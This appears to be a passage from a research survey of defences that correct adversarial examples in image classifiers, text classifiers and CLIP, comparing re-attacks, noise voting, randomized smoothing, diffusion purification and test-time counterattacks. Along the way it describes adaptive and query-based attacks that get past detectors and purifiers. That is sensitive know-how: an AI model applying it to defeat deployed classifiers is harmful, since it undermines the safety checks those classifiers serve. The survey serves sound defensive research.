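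The success rate of 0.999 for HopSkipJump examples on MNIST also depends on which system the attacker queried. These examples came from attacks on the bare classifier, but a service that used voting would return the result of the vote. HopSkipJump's developers tested this situation by running the attack against region-based classification on MNIST. With 2,000 queries per image, it changed the outcome of the vote on 93% of images within an L2 distance of 3.0, and on 82% within an L∞ distance of 0.3. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it did about as well as a white-box attack designed for randomized defences. Against an adversarially trained network, the attack succeeded on only 11% of images within the same L∞ distance, even after 50,000 queries.

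Randomness in the vote slowed the attack only slightly. The attack searched for the boundary where the vote's result changes, and most altered copies of an example just past that boundary get a wrong label.

### Reading how the scores shift

Counting labels discards information, because noise can raise the original label's score without making it the highest. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, use this rise both to detect adversarial examples and to correct them:

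1. For each other label z, take its raw score minus that of the present label y, and measure how much this difference changes on average when noise is added to the input.
2. Subtract the average change for clean images of class y, and divide by the standard deviation of that change.
3. Subtract a threshold for the pair of labels, set so that only about 1% of clean images raise a false alarm.
4. If the result is zero or more for any label, flag the input and return the label with the largest result.

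Suppose an attack makes a classifier label a stop sign "give way". Adding noise raises the score of "stop" relative to "give way" by 2.0, and that of "speed limit" by 0.9. On clean give-way signs, the average increases are 0.5 for "stop", with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 0.7 for "speed limit", with a standard deviation of 0.4. The standardized gains are (2.0 − 0.5)/0.3 = 5 for "stop" and (0.9 − 0.7)/0.4 = 0.5 for "speed limit". With a threshold of 3 for both, the test flags the sign and returns "stop", even if the classifier still labels every noisy copy "give way".

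This makes the test useful for examples well past the boundary. Roth and colleagues mostly used PGD, a close relative of BIM, with a fixed L∞ limit. On average, the label changed after 43% of the perturbation had been applied, and the finished examples were further from the nearest boundary than clean images were (0.37 against 0.27 units). Noise raised the original label's probability faster than any other label's, but on average never made it the highest, so a simple vote would usually have failed.

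Their best results come from a more elaborate version that feeds the standardized gains into a small classifier trained on PGD examples. For a large CIFAR-10 network, PGD reduced accuracy from 96.2% to 2.6%, and the correction raised it to 92.7%. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.2 points. For a smaller network, corrected accuracy was 92.9% against PGD with an L2 limit, which the classifier hadn't been trained on, and 77.9% against the Carlini–Wagner attack. When the attacker chose perturbations that worked on average over 100 noisy copies, corrected accuracy fell to about 56% on all three networks they tested.

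Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, replied that this last attack was not the right one for testing the defence. Their own attack first records the average scores of clean images in the target class, with and without noise. It then perturbs an image until its scores with and without noise resemble those averages. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of clean images, the test detected at most 2.2% of these adversarial examples, although the perturbations were no larger than before. Any example the test misses keeps its wrong label.

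Hosseini and colleagues also trained a new detector on their own examples. It caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% after they adapted the attack again. They conclude that the shift under noise comes from how common attacks work and is not a necessary feature of adversarial examples. Their attack uses the model's gradient, so their results don't show how many queries a black-box attacker would need for the same result. Neither study tested query attacks.

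### What randomized smoothing guarantees

Randomized smoothing turns the vote into a classifier with a proven guarantee. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and returns the label that the bare classifier is most likely to give. Let a be the probability of this label and b that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that no perturbation with an L2 norm below

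R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b))

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.5, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64.

The proof for two labels uses the flat boundary again. Perturbing the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers that give the top label to a fraction a of the original cloud, one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift loses the most votes for that label. The boundary is σΦ⁻¹(a) from the centre of the cloud, so after any shorter shift, more than half of the copies still get the top label. Since this is the worst case, the guarantee holds for any classifier.

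A defender can apply this to rectification without knowing the original image. If the vote on an incoming image has a radius of 0.64 and the attacker moved the image by less than that, the vote on the original would give the same label. Whether that label is correct depends on how accurate the vote is on clean images.

The noise must be large to give a useful radius. On an ImageNet photograph, σ = 0.5 gives noise with a length of about 194 units, nearly twenty times the longest that Morimoto and colleagues tried. An ordinary classifier can't recognize images this noisy, so developers train it on them. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 results for an earlier smoothing method. At a radius of 0.5 in the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes to all values), the method gave a correct and guaranteed answer for 12.8% of images with an ordinary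 classifier and 60.4% with one trained on noise. A provider therefore can't simply add smoothing to an existing classifier the way it could add a re-attack.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed the correct label for 49% of ImageNet images within an L2 radius of 0.5, 37% within 1.0 and 12% within 3.0. The guarantee at 3.0 required so much noise that accuracy on clean images was only 44%. A radius of 1.0 would cover a typical HopSkipJump perturbation after 20,000 queries to an undefended classifier (0.84), but not the average LocalSearch perturbation (6.4).

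More recent methods have improved on these results. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports higher guaranteed accuracy than standard smoothing at nearly ten times the speed. Standard smoothing is slow because it estimates a and b by sampling, which takes thousands to tens of thousands of classifications per image, according to *LipNeXt* (2026). Sampling also leaves a small chance, usually below 0.1%, that a guarantee is false, and reducing that chance requires more copies.

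The guarantee also covers only the kind of change it was proved for. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that take an image and a written prompt, but its guarantees cover only norm-bounded or geometric changes to the image, not changes to the prompt.

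## Removing the perturbation with masks, filters and generative models

A re-attack leaves the attacker's perturbation in the image and adds a small one of its own. Other rectifiers try to erase the perturbation before classifying the image. If this works, the defender gets a usable image as well as a label. However, the defender doesn't know which part of the image is perturbation, so any of these methods may erase details that the classifier needs.

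### Blurring the pixels behind the wrong label

Kao and colleagues search for the perturbation with explanation techniques, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a classifier's answer. Their first method uses Grad-CAM, which maps the regions that support a label from the activity in the network's last convolutional layer:

1. Map the regions of the adversarial image that support its wrong label.
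2. Pick some of the pixels in those regions at random, and delete them or replace them with their values in a blurred copy of the image.
3. Classify the result, repeat with other random choices, and derive the final label from all the answers.

Deleting pixels in regions chosen with Grad-CAM worked poorly. On CIFAR-10, variants of this method recovered between 14% and 57% of the labels, depending on the attack. Kao and colleagues found that each image needed its own settings, and that Grad-CAM often highlighted the wrong regions in such small images. Deleting pixels also creates black edges that can hide the features of the original object.

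Their second method, based on a technique called iGOS, chooses pixels individually:

1. Blur the whole adversarial image.
2. Give each pixel a mask value M between 0 and 1, and blend the two images as M × (adversarial image) + (1 − M) × (blurred image).
3. Adjust the mask by gradient descent so that the blend scores lower for the wrong label.
4. Stop once the score has fallen far enough, and classify the blend.

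For example, if a pixel has the value 0.9 in the adversarial image and 0.5 in the blurred one, a mask value of 0.25 gives 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6. The original iGOS also penalizes large or ragged masks. Kao and colleagues dropped these penalties because they wanted to pick out single pixels instead of smooth areas. They limited the number of rounds because too many would destroy the image's real features.

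This second method resembles a re-attack, since both follow gradients that lower the wrong label's score. But the mask can move a pixel only towards its blurred value, so it may not be able to take the shortest route across the decision boundary.

### Filters for the whole image

Simpler methods change the image without locating the perturbation. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. JPEG compression discards fine detail, where much of a perturbation may lie. A denoising autoencoder is a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. Kao and colleagues tested all three, along with turning random pixels black.

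Morimoto and colleagues compare these results with their own. Each cell in the table below gives the rectification success rate on MNIST, then on CIFAR-10. The last row gives the lowest rate among the three re-attacks.

| Method | FGSM (L∞) | BIM (L2) | BIM (L∞) | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.037 / 0.093 | 0.111 / 0.000 | 0.095 / 0.051 | 0.000 / 0.404 |
| Random pixels to black | 0.280 / 0.190 | 0.320 / 0.120 | 0.280 / 0.180 | 0.260 / 0.250 |
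| Gaussian blur | 0.389 / 0.279 | 0.616 / 0.271 | 0.459 / 0.322 | 0.389 / 0.277 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.500 / 0.455 | 0.760 / 0.446 | 0.581 / 0.617 | 0.621 / 0.731 |
| iGOS mask | 0.889 / 0.581 | 0.949 / 0.616 | 0.905 / 0.729 | 0.972 / 0.936 |
| Re-attack | 0.993 / 0.990 | 0.992 / 0.995 | 0.998 / 0.997 | 1.000 / 0.998 |

All four attacks are white-box, and only the last row comes from Morimoto and colleagues' own experiments. They copied the other rows from Kao and colleagues' paper, which doesn't disclose its test images or classifier weights, so they could not repeat the tests exactly. For each attack they took the better of two iGOS variants, with and without JPEG compression beforehand, which slightly favours the mask. The table leaves out the attack on which the mask did worst, FGSM in the L2 norm, where it recovered 47% on CIFAR-10.

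Kao and colleagues don't state how many examples they used, but the number appears to be very small. Eight of their CIFAR-10 rates for the Carlini–Wagner attack, from 0.255 to 0.936, are multiples of 1/47 to three decimal places, which fits a sample of 47 examples. The rates for FGSM in the L∞ norm fit a sample of 43 equally well. With 43 examples, a rate of 0.581 has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the re-attack's 41-point lead against FGSM is far too large to be chance. Against Carlini–Wagner, the mask's rate of 0.936 would mean 44 successes and three failures.

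The zero for JPEG compression on MNIST is odd, because a vote among noisy copies could correct nearly all Carlini–Wagner examples there. The compression may have been too mild to matter, or the attack may have used different settings. JPEG compression was more useful on larger photographs. On a 15-class subset of ImageNet, adding it to the mask raised the success rate against L∞ PGD from 57% to 93%.

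### A detector and a rectifier from the same maps

Kao and colleagues assumed that a good detector existed. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety*, had already built X-Ensemble, a system that uses explanation maps to both detect and rectify adversarial examples.

Its detector computes four different maps of how each pixel influences the current label. A separate small network examines each map, a fifth examines the image itself, and a random forest combines their verdicts. A random forest is a collection of decision trees. It has no gradient, which makes it harder to attack directly. If the forest flags an image, the rectifier takes over:

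1. Among the networks that flagged the image, find the one that is most certain, and use its map.
2. Mark every pixel whose influence exceeds a threshold between the map's lowest and highest values. For CIFAR-10 the threshold is 90% of the way up.
3. Change each marked pixel with a probability of one half, by adding random noise as strong as the normal variation between the image's pixels.
4. Classify the result with a version of the classifier that has had further training on such images.

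Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker who follows the gradient makes the largest changes to the most influential pixels. In a preliminary test, they set the most influential 5% of pixels to zero, and about a third of the adversarial examples no longer fooled the classifier.

DeepFool reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 86% to zero, and X-Ensemble brought it back to 71%. If the gain came only from images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly, X-Ensemble restored the correct label to about 83% of them. Against untargeted PGD, which changes nearly every pixel, it raised accuracy only from 8% to 41%. On 20 ImageNet classes, it raised accuracy from 2% to 75% against the same attack, so dense perturbations are not always a problem. X-Ensemble lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by four percentage points.

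Wang and colleagues also tried to fool the classifier and the detector together. For targeted PGD on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 67% under this attack and 62% when the attacker did not know about the defence. An attacker who knows the defence can always reuse the examples made without that knowledge, so accuracy should have been no higher than 62%, and the 67% overstates the system's resistance.

### When the attack changes a few pixels strongly

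LocalSearch raises a different problem because it changes a few pixels by a large amount. Neither Kao and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested rectification on such examples. Wang and colleagues' "black-box" attacks are transfer attacks. The closest result is for OnePixel, a score-based attack that Wang and colleagues allowed to change three pixels, but they tested only detection. On CIFAR-10, X-Ensemble ranked a OnePixel example as more suspicious than a clean image 83% of the time, compared with at least 98% for the other attacks in that test.

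In principle, strong isolated changes are easy to remove. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel leaves 16% of the change at a lone altered pixel and spreads the rest over its neighbours, which cuts the change's L2 length to 28% of its original value. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of itself and its eight neighbours, would remove a lone outlier entirely. However, LocalSearch's changes can form clusters, and a median filter fails where five of the nine pixels are altered. Blurring also damages the rest of the image, which probably explains its low success rates on CIFAR-10 even against small perturbations.

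A mask avoids most of that damage if it covers the altered pixels, but LocalSearch follows the gradient only loosely, so a mask over the most influential pixels could miss most of its changes. One of X-Ensemble's maps, made with integrated gradients, can also miss pixels that LocalSearch darkens. It multiplies each pixel's influence by the difference between that pixel and the same pixel in a black image. If LocalSearch turns a bright pixel almost black, this difference is close to zero, so the pixel gets little weight in the map.

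Erasing the perturbation also moves these examples farther than necessary, since a short sideways move is enough to change the label. The vote among noisy copies did poorly on them, but noise is cruder than a filter or a mask, so that result doesn't show how well filters or masks would work.

### Adding noise and taking it away again

Generative models offer a more powerful filter because they have learned what clean images look like. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove random noise from images, and image generators use it to turn pure noise into a picture. In 2022 Nie and colleagues proposed DiffPure, which uses such a model to clean adversarial examples. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, set out the procedure:

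1. Shrink the input x' slightly and add normally distributed noise z: x_t = √a · x' + √(1 − a) · z. The number a falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noise steps t grows.
2. Have the network estimate the noise in x_t. Write ẑ for its estimate.
3. Subtract the estimate and undo the shrinking: x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − a) · ẑ)/√a. DiffPure originally spread this over 100 small steps.
4. Classify x̂.

DiffPure usually adds 100 of the 1,000 steps of noise used to generate images. With a standard schedule, a is then about 0.90, and the noise on a CIFAR-10 image is about 9.4 units long, or 0.17 in a typical pixel value. The vote among noisy copies failed on such images with about this much noise, so DiffPure can use it only because of the denoising step.

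The formulas also show why erasing the attack conflicts with preserving the image. Write x' = x + δ and s = √((1 − a)/a). If the denoising takes a single step, the result is

x̂ = x + δ + s(z − ẑ).

If the network's estimate ẑ equals the added noise z, denoising returns the adversarial example unchanged. The perturbation δ is removed only if the estimate includes it as well, so that ẑ = z + δ/s. More noise makes s larger and the required error δ/s smaller. But a network that treats an unfamiliar pattern as noise can also remove real detail, and heavy noise destroys detail that the network then has to replace with generated detail.

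Li and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack. Increasing the noise steps from 100 to 150 raised robust accuracy from 42.2% to 49.0% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.4% to 87.9%. Robust accuracy is the accuracy on images that an attacker may change within a set limit. Their method, ADBM, reduces the trade-off by training the network on adversarial images to misestimate the noise by the amount needed to recover the clean image. It raised robust accuracy from 42.2% to 47.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only about half a point.

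When the third step used a faster procedure, denoising with one pass through the network gave almost the same robust accuracy as 100 passes.

### Purification against query attacks

Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Purify++*, report the closest figures to a rectification success rate. They purified CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the classifier without purification, which had reduced its accuracy to zero. DiffPure restored accuracy to 89.6% in the L∞ norm and 90.4% in the L2 norm, and Purify++, their improved version, reached 91.3% in both. The classifier alone was about 95% accurate on clean images, so DiffPure recovered the correct label in roughly 94% of the cases where the attack had changed it. Re-attacks did better on most white-box examples, though the networks and attacks differ.

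AutoAttack relies mostly on gradients, so tests with query attacks matter more here. Li and colleagues ran the query attacks RayS, Square Attack and SPSA on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with an L∞ limit of 8/255. SPSA is a score-based attack that estimates the gradient from 128 random samples at each step. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Defence | Clean | RayS | Square | SPSA |
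|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 16.9 | 9.1 | 13.5 |
| Best adversarial training | 95.6 | 75.2 | 67.2 | 80.4 |
| DiffPure | 93.9 | 93.0 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| ADBM | 93.5 | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.5 |

The attacks lower DiffPure's accuracy by less than two points, and most of the loss already appears on clean images. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues report 85.4% accuracy for DiffPure under L∞ Square Attack and 91.2% for Purify++. The added noise probably helps by covering the perturbation and by making the answers to an attacker's queries unreliable. SPSA averages out part of this randomness, but it did no better than Square Attack.

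These attacks all change many pixels, each within a small limit. A change of 8/255 to a pixel value is less than a fifth of the noise that DiffPure adds. LocalSearch makes larger changes to fewer pixels. If it spreads its average CIFAR-10 perturbation of 5.756 units over about 3% of the pixels, each altered value moves by roughly 0.6, more than three times the typical noise. The noise would not hide such a pixel, so the network would have to identify it as out of place. The query tests above don't include this case.

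### How later tests lowered the first claims

The early claims for DiffPure against white-box attacks have held up much less well. An attacker who knows about the purifier has to compute a gradient through dozens of denoising steps, which takes a great deal of memory, and the added noise changes that gradient on every run. Early tests therefore used approximations, and a poor gradient makes a defence look strong. Li and colleagues collected the results for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255:

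| How the attack obtained its gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Replacing the purifier's gradient with a simple approximation | 81.4% |
| Adjoint method, used by Nie and colleagues in 2022 | 71.3% |
| Full gradient, with fewer steps or samples (2023) | 53.5% |
| Closer approximation of the denoising steps (2023) | 51.1% |
| Full gradient, 200 steps with 20 noise samples each (2024) | 45.8% |

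The fourth row comes from Lee and Kim, who objected in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) that the adjoint method depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. The last attack calls the denoising network 400,000 times for a single image. Doubling its steps or its samples did not lower accuracy further, so the figure may be close to the true one for this kind of attack. Zhang and colleagues got 83.3% for Purify++ using the approximation in the first row, which gave 81.4% for DiffPure, so their result is little evidence of how Purify++ would perform against a full gradient.

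*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how easily an attack can fail unnoticed. Its first attack on a diffusion purifier used approximate gradients and left accuracy at 69%. A second attack, which took two days on two graphics processors, left it at 28.1% on average, or 14.1% by a worst-case estimate. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that researchers still disagree on how to treat a purifier's randomness in such tests. Developers have begun to adopt the stricter methods. *NADD* (2026) tests a new purifier with 20 noise samples per gradient and repeats the warning that the adjoint method can overstate robustness.

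Filters that need little computation fail in the same way. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that work with web-shop pages. Against an attacker who did not account for the filter, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. When the attacker optimized the perturbation to survive the filter, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1%. The samples were small (60 pages), but the drops are large. Masks estimated from the input gave no extra protection on these pages, and the protection came from the overall amount of noise.

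These stronger attacks all use gradients, so they don't overturn the results against Square Attack and RayS, but they show that those results depend on what the attacker can see.

### Replacing rare words

Frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS) applies the idea of a filter to text. Attacks that swap words for synonyms often end up with unusual ones, because the classifier has seen them too seldom to handle them well. FGWS therefore replaces rare words with common ones:

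1. Find the words that occur in the training texts less often than a set threshold.
2. Replace each with its most frequent synonym, if that is more common.
3. Classify the new text. If the score of the original label has dropped by more than a set amount, flag the text as adversarial and use the new label.

Suppose an attacker changes "dull" to "leaden" in a film review, and the classifier's score for "positive" rises to 0.80. If "leaden" appears 4 times in the training texts and "dull" appears 900 times, FGWS changes "leaden" back to "dull", and the score falls to 0.15. This drop exceeds a threshold of 0.3, so FGWS flags the review and returns "negative". As Morimoto and colleagues point out, the method needs data from the right domain, which in this case means the word counts.

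An attacker can avoid the filter by choosing common words. FGWS always makes the same replacements, so someone who queries the defended system can see which substitutions get through. When Wang, Xiong and He compared FGWS with the newer RS&V, such queries cut FGWS's accuracy on AG News from at least 76% to between 43% and 51%.

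## Perturbing every input without a detector

A re-attack needs a detector to exclude clean inputs, but some other defences don't. They compute a small perturbation for every input, clean or adversarial, and return the classifier's label for the perturbed version. The perturbation has to change wrong labels and preserve correct ones, although the defender doesn't know which labels are wrong.

These defences find each input's perturbation with the same gradient steps that attackers use, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). They differ in the quantity they try to raise or lower, which determines whether they can restore any correct labels.

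### What the change aims at

Hedge Defense, which Boxi Wu and colleagues proposed in 2021, raises the classifier's loss for all labels at once. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, write its objective as

maximize Σ −log F_k(x + δ) over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255,

where the sum runs over all K labels. The defence takes 20 PGD steps from a random starting point. Its developers reasoned that wrongly classified images have stronger gradients than correctly classified ones. The change should therefore quickly lower confidence in a wrong label and hardly affect a correct one.

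The formula doesn't guarantee this. The scores add up to 1, so they can't all fall. The gradient of the sum with respect to the raw score z_k is K·F_k − 1, which is positive for every label that scores above the average of 1/K. Small steps therefore tend to raise the scores of those labels and lower the rest. With two labels, small steps only strengthen the current label, whether it is right or wrong.

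With ten labels, Hedge Defense can change a wrong label, but mainly when another label scores almost as high. If the wrong label scores 0.45 and the original label 0.40, the gradient pushes up both raw scores, with weights of 3.5 and 3.0, and the original label overtakes if its raw score responds more strongly to changes in the image. If the wrong label scores 0.99, the gradient pushes up only that label's raw score.

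Mao and colleagues, also in 2021, left the labels out of the objective. They train an extra network g on the classifier's internal activations. It learns to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same image and different representations to different images. For a new input, the defence tries to restore this consistency. In outline, it solves

minimize L(g(t₁(x + δ)), g(t₂(x + δ))) over δ,

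where t₁ and t₂ are random alterations and the loss L is low when g treats the two versions as the same image. The method assumes that an attack on the label also damages this consistency, so that repairing one may repair the other. It can change a wrong label, but nothing in the objective points to the correct one.

The anti-adversary layer does the opposite of a re-attack. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, take the classifier's present label y and

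minimize −log F_y(x + δ) over δ,

usually in two steps. This raises the confidence in whatever label the input already has. Correct labels stay correct, so the layer costs almost no accuracy on clean images. Wrong labels stay wrong for the same reason, so the layer can't rectify an adversarial example. Croce and colleagues saw a label change now and then through numerical error, but this stopped when they made the steps smaller.

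The most recent of the four objectives is for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP converts both into lists of numbers called embeddings, and it labels an image by finding the caption, such as "a photo of a dog", whose embedding is most similar. The test-time counterattack that Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, propose pushes the image's embedding E(x) away from where it stands:

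maximize ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255.

This can change a wrong label, but if the encoder is roughly linear near the image, δ and −δ move the embedding equally far. The objective then has the same value for a step back towards the original label and a step further away, so the random starting point determines which step is taken.

### How the anti-adversary layer raised accuracy without correcting labels

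Alfarra and colleagues tested their layer on a CIFAR-10 classifier with NES, a score-based attack that estimates the gradient from the scores of randomly altered copies of the image. With 10,000 queries per image, NES lowered accuracy from 93.7% to 4.8%. The layer raised accuracy under this attack to 72.7% and left accuracy on clean images at 93.7%. On ImageNet, the layer raised accuracy under NES from 21.0% to 66.0%.

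Since the layer doesn't change any label, the adversarial examples still existed and the attack must have failed to find them. A classifier with two labels shows how this can happen. Let the score of label A be 1/(1 + e^(−f)), as in the earlier linear example, and suppose the layer moves f by 10 in favour of the current label.

For an image where f is 2, the bare classifier gives A a score of 0.881. If a trial change lowers f to 1.9, the score drops to 0.870, and the attacker can see that the change helped. With the layer, the attacker instead sees the scores for f = 12 and f = 11.9. Both round to 0.99999 and they differ by less than a millionth, so NES has almost no information for estimating a gradient.

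The layer doesn't move the decision boundary, however. It returns a score of 0.99995 for A just before f reaches zero and 0.00005 just after, because it then pushes f the other way. The score now changes abruptly at the boundary instead of gradually, but an attack that reads only the label never used the gradual change.

Croce and colleagues tested this with RayS, an attack that uses only labels. They chose the system for which Alfarra and colleagues had reported their strongest result, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 79.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. With 10,000 queries per image and an L∞ limit of 8/255, RayS left 66.6% accuracy both with and without the layer. Alfarra and colleagues had found that the score-based Square Attack left 80.7% with the layer and 66.2% without it, so RayS did about as well against the defended network as Square Attack did against the undefended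 one.

Alfarra and colleagues had run label-only attacks on 100 images. Accuracy under Boundary Attack was 86.0% both with and without the layer, only two points below the 88.0% on clean images. Croce and colleagues suspect that the attack was set up incorrectly or stopped too soon.

There is also a proof that the layer slows SimBA, a simple score-based attack. SimBA tries a step of length ε in a random direction, and the layer moves back by (1 − c)ε along the same line, which leaves a step of cε. For small steps, the attack then needs about 1/c times as many queries. If the layer's step is at least as long as SimBA's, the attack makes no progress. But the proof assumes that the layer moves along the direction the attacker happened to try. The proof also adds the layer's correction to the attacker's own image, which a real attacker wouldn't do, and it counts queries until the loss levels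 off, not until the label changes.

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that any example that fools the bare classifier also fools the defended one. They call the bare classifier's robust accuracy a lower bound on the defended classifier's worst-case accuracy, but it is also an upper bound because the layer keeps every label. Before the re-test, they argued that such worst cases may matter little in practice because realistic attackers see only a model's outputs.

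This is a good argument against judging a defence only by white-box attacks, but it doesn't address the RayS result. RayS needs less access than NES, since anyone who can read the scores can also read the top label. The layer could still be useful if label-only attacks need far more queries. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2021, because a label-only attack has fooled commercial image services in 10 to 20 queries.

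### Re-tests of Hedge Defense and Mao and colleagues' method

The main results for the other two 2021 defences came from attacking the bare classifier and then giving the finished examples to the defended system. This is a reasonable way to measure rectification if the examples are adversarial, but many of these were not. By default, AutoAttack returns the clean image when its attack fails, and it often fails against adversarially trained classifiers, which both studies used.

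When Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that adapt to each input, they instead kept the altered image with the highest loss, even if it hadn't fooled the bare classifier. This change alone lowered the accuracy of Mao and colleagues' method from 67.0% to 63.9%. Croce and colleagues then attacked the defended systems directly by approximating the gradient through the defence and averaging it over random runs, 4 for Hedge Defense and 16 for Mao and colleagues' method.

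The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for the undefended classifier, for the defended system when the attacker ignores the defence, and for the defended system under an adaptive attack. The first three rows are for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255. The last row, from a study described below, averages results over six datasets with a limit of 4/255.

| Defence | Bare classifier | Defence ignored | Adaptive attack |
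|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge Defense | 63.0 | 65.9 | 61.0 |
| Mao and colleagues | 59.4 | 63.9 | 58.4 |
| Anti-adversary layer | 63.7 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| CLIP counterattack | 0.05 | 16.5 | 1.3 |

The difference between the first two columns reflects rectification, because the examples were finished before the defence was applied. Hedge Defense raised accuracy by 2.9 points. The attack had left 37% of the images with a wrong label, so the defence corrected a net 8% of those. On two other adversarially trained networks, it raised accuracy by 6.3 and 9.1 points, correcting a net 15% and 17% of wrong labels. Some of these images were already misclassified before the attack, and the attack pushed the rest as far past the boundary as the limit allowed. The figures are therefore not directly comparable with the re-attack's success rates of over 90%, but they suggest that Hedge Defense corrects only a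 small share of wrong labels.

Even these gains disappeared under adaptive attacks. The Hedge Defense paper had reported 65.7% for the first network, but Croce and colleagues found 61.0%, two points below the bare classifier. On the other two networks, the defended system scored within 0.2 points of the bare classifier. The test used 1,000 images, so the loss on the first network is weak evidence of harm, but the results show no benefit. Hedge Defense can do harm in principle by pushing a correctly classified image across a nearby boundary.

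Mao and colleagues reported a corresponding figure of 63.8% for their method, while Croce and colleagues found 58.4%, compared with 59.4% for the bare classifier. Croce and colleagues had to process images in batches of 50 instead of 512, which may have weakened the defence. However, their results for attacks that ignored the defence matched the published ones, so the smaller batches probably don't explain the drop.

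The method needs other images for comparison, and the published code takes them from the same batch of attacked images. Croce and colleagues also tested it with separate images that the attacker couldn't see. The method then did no better than the bare classifier, even when the attack ignored the defence. The original gain from rectification may therefore have depended on having other attacked images in the batch.

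The defences also take much more computation than the classifier alone. In Croce and colleagues' measurements, the anti-adversary layer made classification 8 times slower, Hedge Defense 46 times and Mao and colleagues' method 407 times. Without a detector, every clean input requires this extra computation too.

### Counterattacking with CLIP

The counterattack for CLIP changes many more labels, partly because it doesn't treat every input alike. Xing and colleagues first add random noise to the image and measure how far its embedding moves. They found that PGD examples move unusually little under weak noise, which they call "false stability". The defence then works as follows:

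1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to each pixel value, and divide the distance the embedding moves by the embedding's length.
2. If the result is 0.2 or more, treat the image as clean, keep the noise and classify the image.
3. Otherwise, take two to five gradient steps that push the embedding further from its starting point.
4. Average the changes from all the steps, giving the later ones more weight, and classify the result.

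The threshold in the second step acts as a simple detector. Xing and colleagues chose it using only clean images. Raising it to 0.4 would have increased accuracy on attacked images from 39.2% to 44.5%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 59.8% to 47.8%.

They tested the defence on 16 datasets with PGD examples made for undefended CLIP. With an L∞ limit of 1/255, the attack lowered average accuracy from 61.5% to 2.7%, and the counterattack raised it to 39.2%, recovering 62% of the lost accuracy. With a limit of 4/255, the counterattack recovered about a third of the loss, raising accuracy from 0.1% to 20.6%. The longer counterattack used in this second test also lowered accuracy on clean images, from 59.7% to 34.0% on ImageNet.

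Xing and colleagues adapted the two older defences to CLIP for comparison. At the limit of 1/255, accuracy was 13.8% with Hedge Defense, 12.0% with the anti-adversary layer and 3.9% with random noise alone. The anti-adversary layer's result is surprising because the method should keep every label. The adapted version probably changes some labels because it only makes the image more similar to the caption it already matches best, and another caption's similarity can rise faster during those steps and overtake it.

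The counterattack did much worse in later tests. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, attacked with 100 PGD steps instead of 10, with the limit of 4/255. Average accuracy on ten datasets with the counterattack was then 6.8%, and 8.4% under AutoAttack. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, attribute such drops in CLIP defences to a fixed correction strength, since a defender doesn't know how strong the attack was.

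A stronger counterattack may not help if it moves the image in the wrong direction. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, point out that moving away from the adversarial embedding does not necessarily lead to the correct class. *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that, under strong attacks, the counterattacked image often drifts towards a wrong caption and is misclassified when it ends up close to the correct caption's strongest competitor. A re-attack can fail similarly when a third class is nearer than the original class.

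Xing and colleagues described an adaptive attack on their method but didn't report running it. Su and Balogh ran an attack that they credit to that paper, and average accuracy on six datasets fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) still tests with examples made against undefended CLIP, on the grounds that attackers can download the public model but don't know what defence a provider has added. This is plausible for transfer attacks, but a query attacker receives the defended system's answers and so adapts to the defence without having to know about it.

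The methods meant to replace the counterattack have the same difficulty. Kim and Um's version counterattacks both the image and a randomly altered copy, and sets the strength for each by how far its embedding moves under further alterations. It reached 45.2% under the 100-step attack, but 17.5% when the attack took the defence into account.

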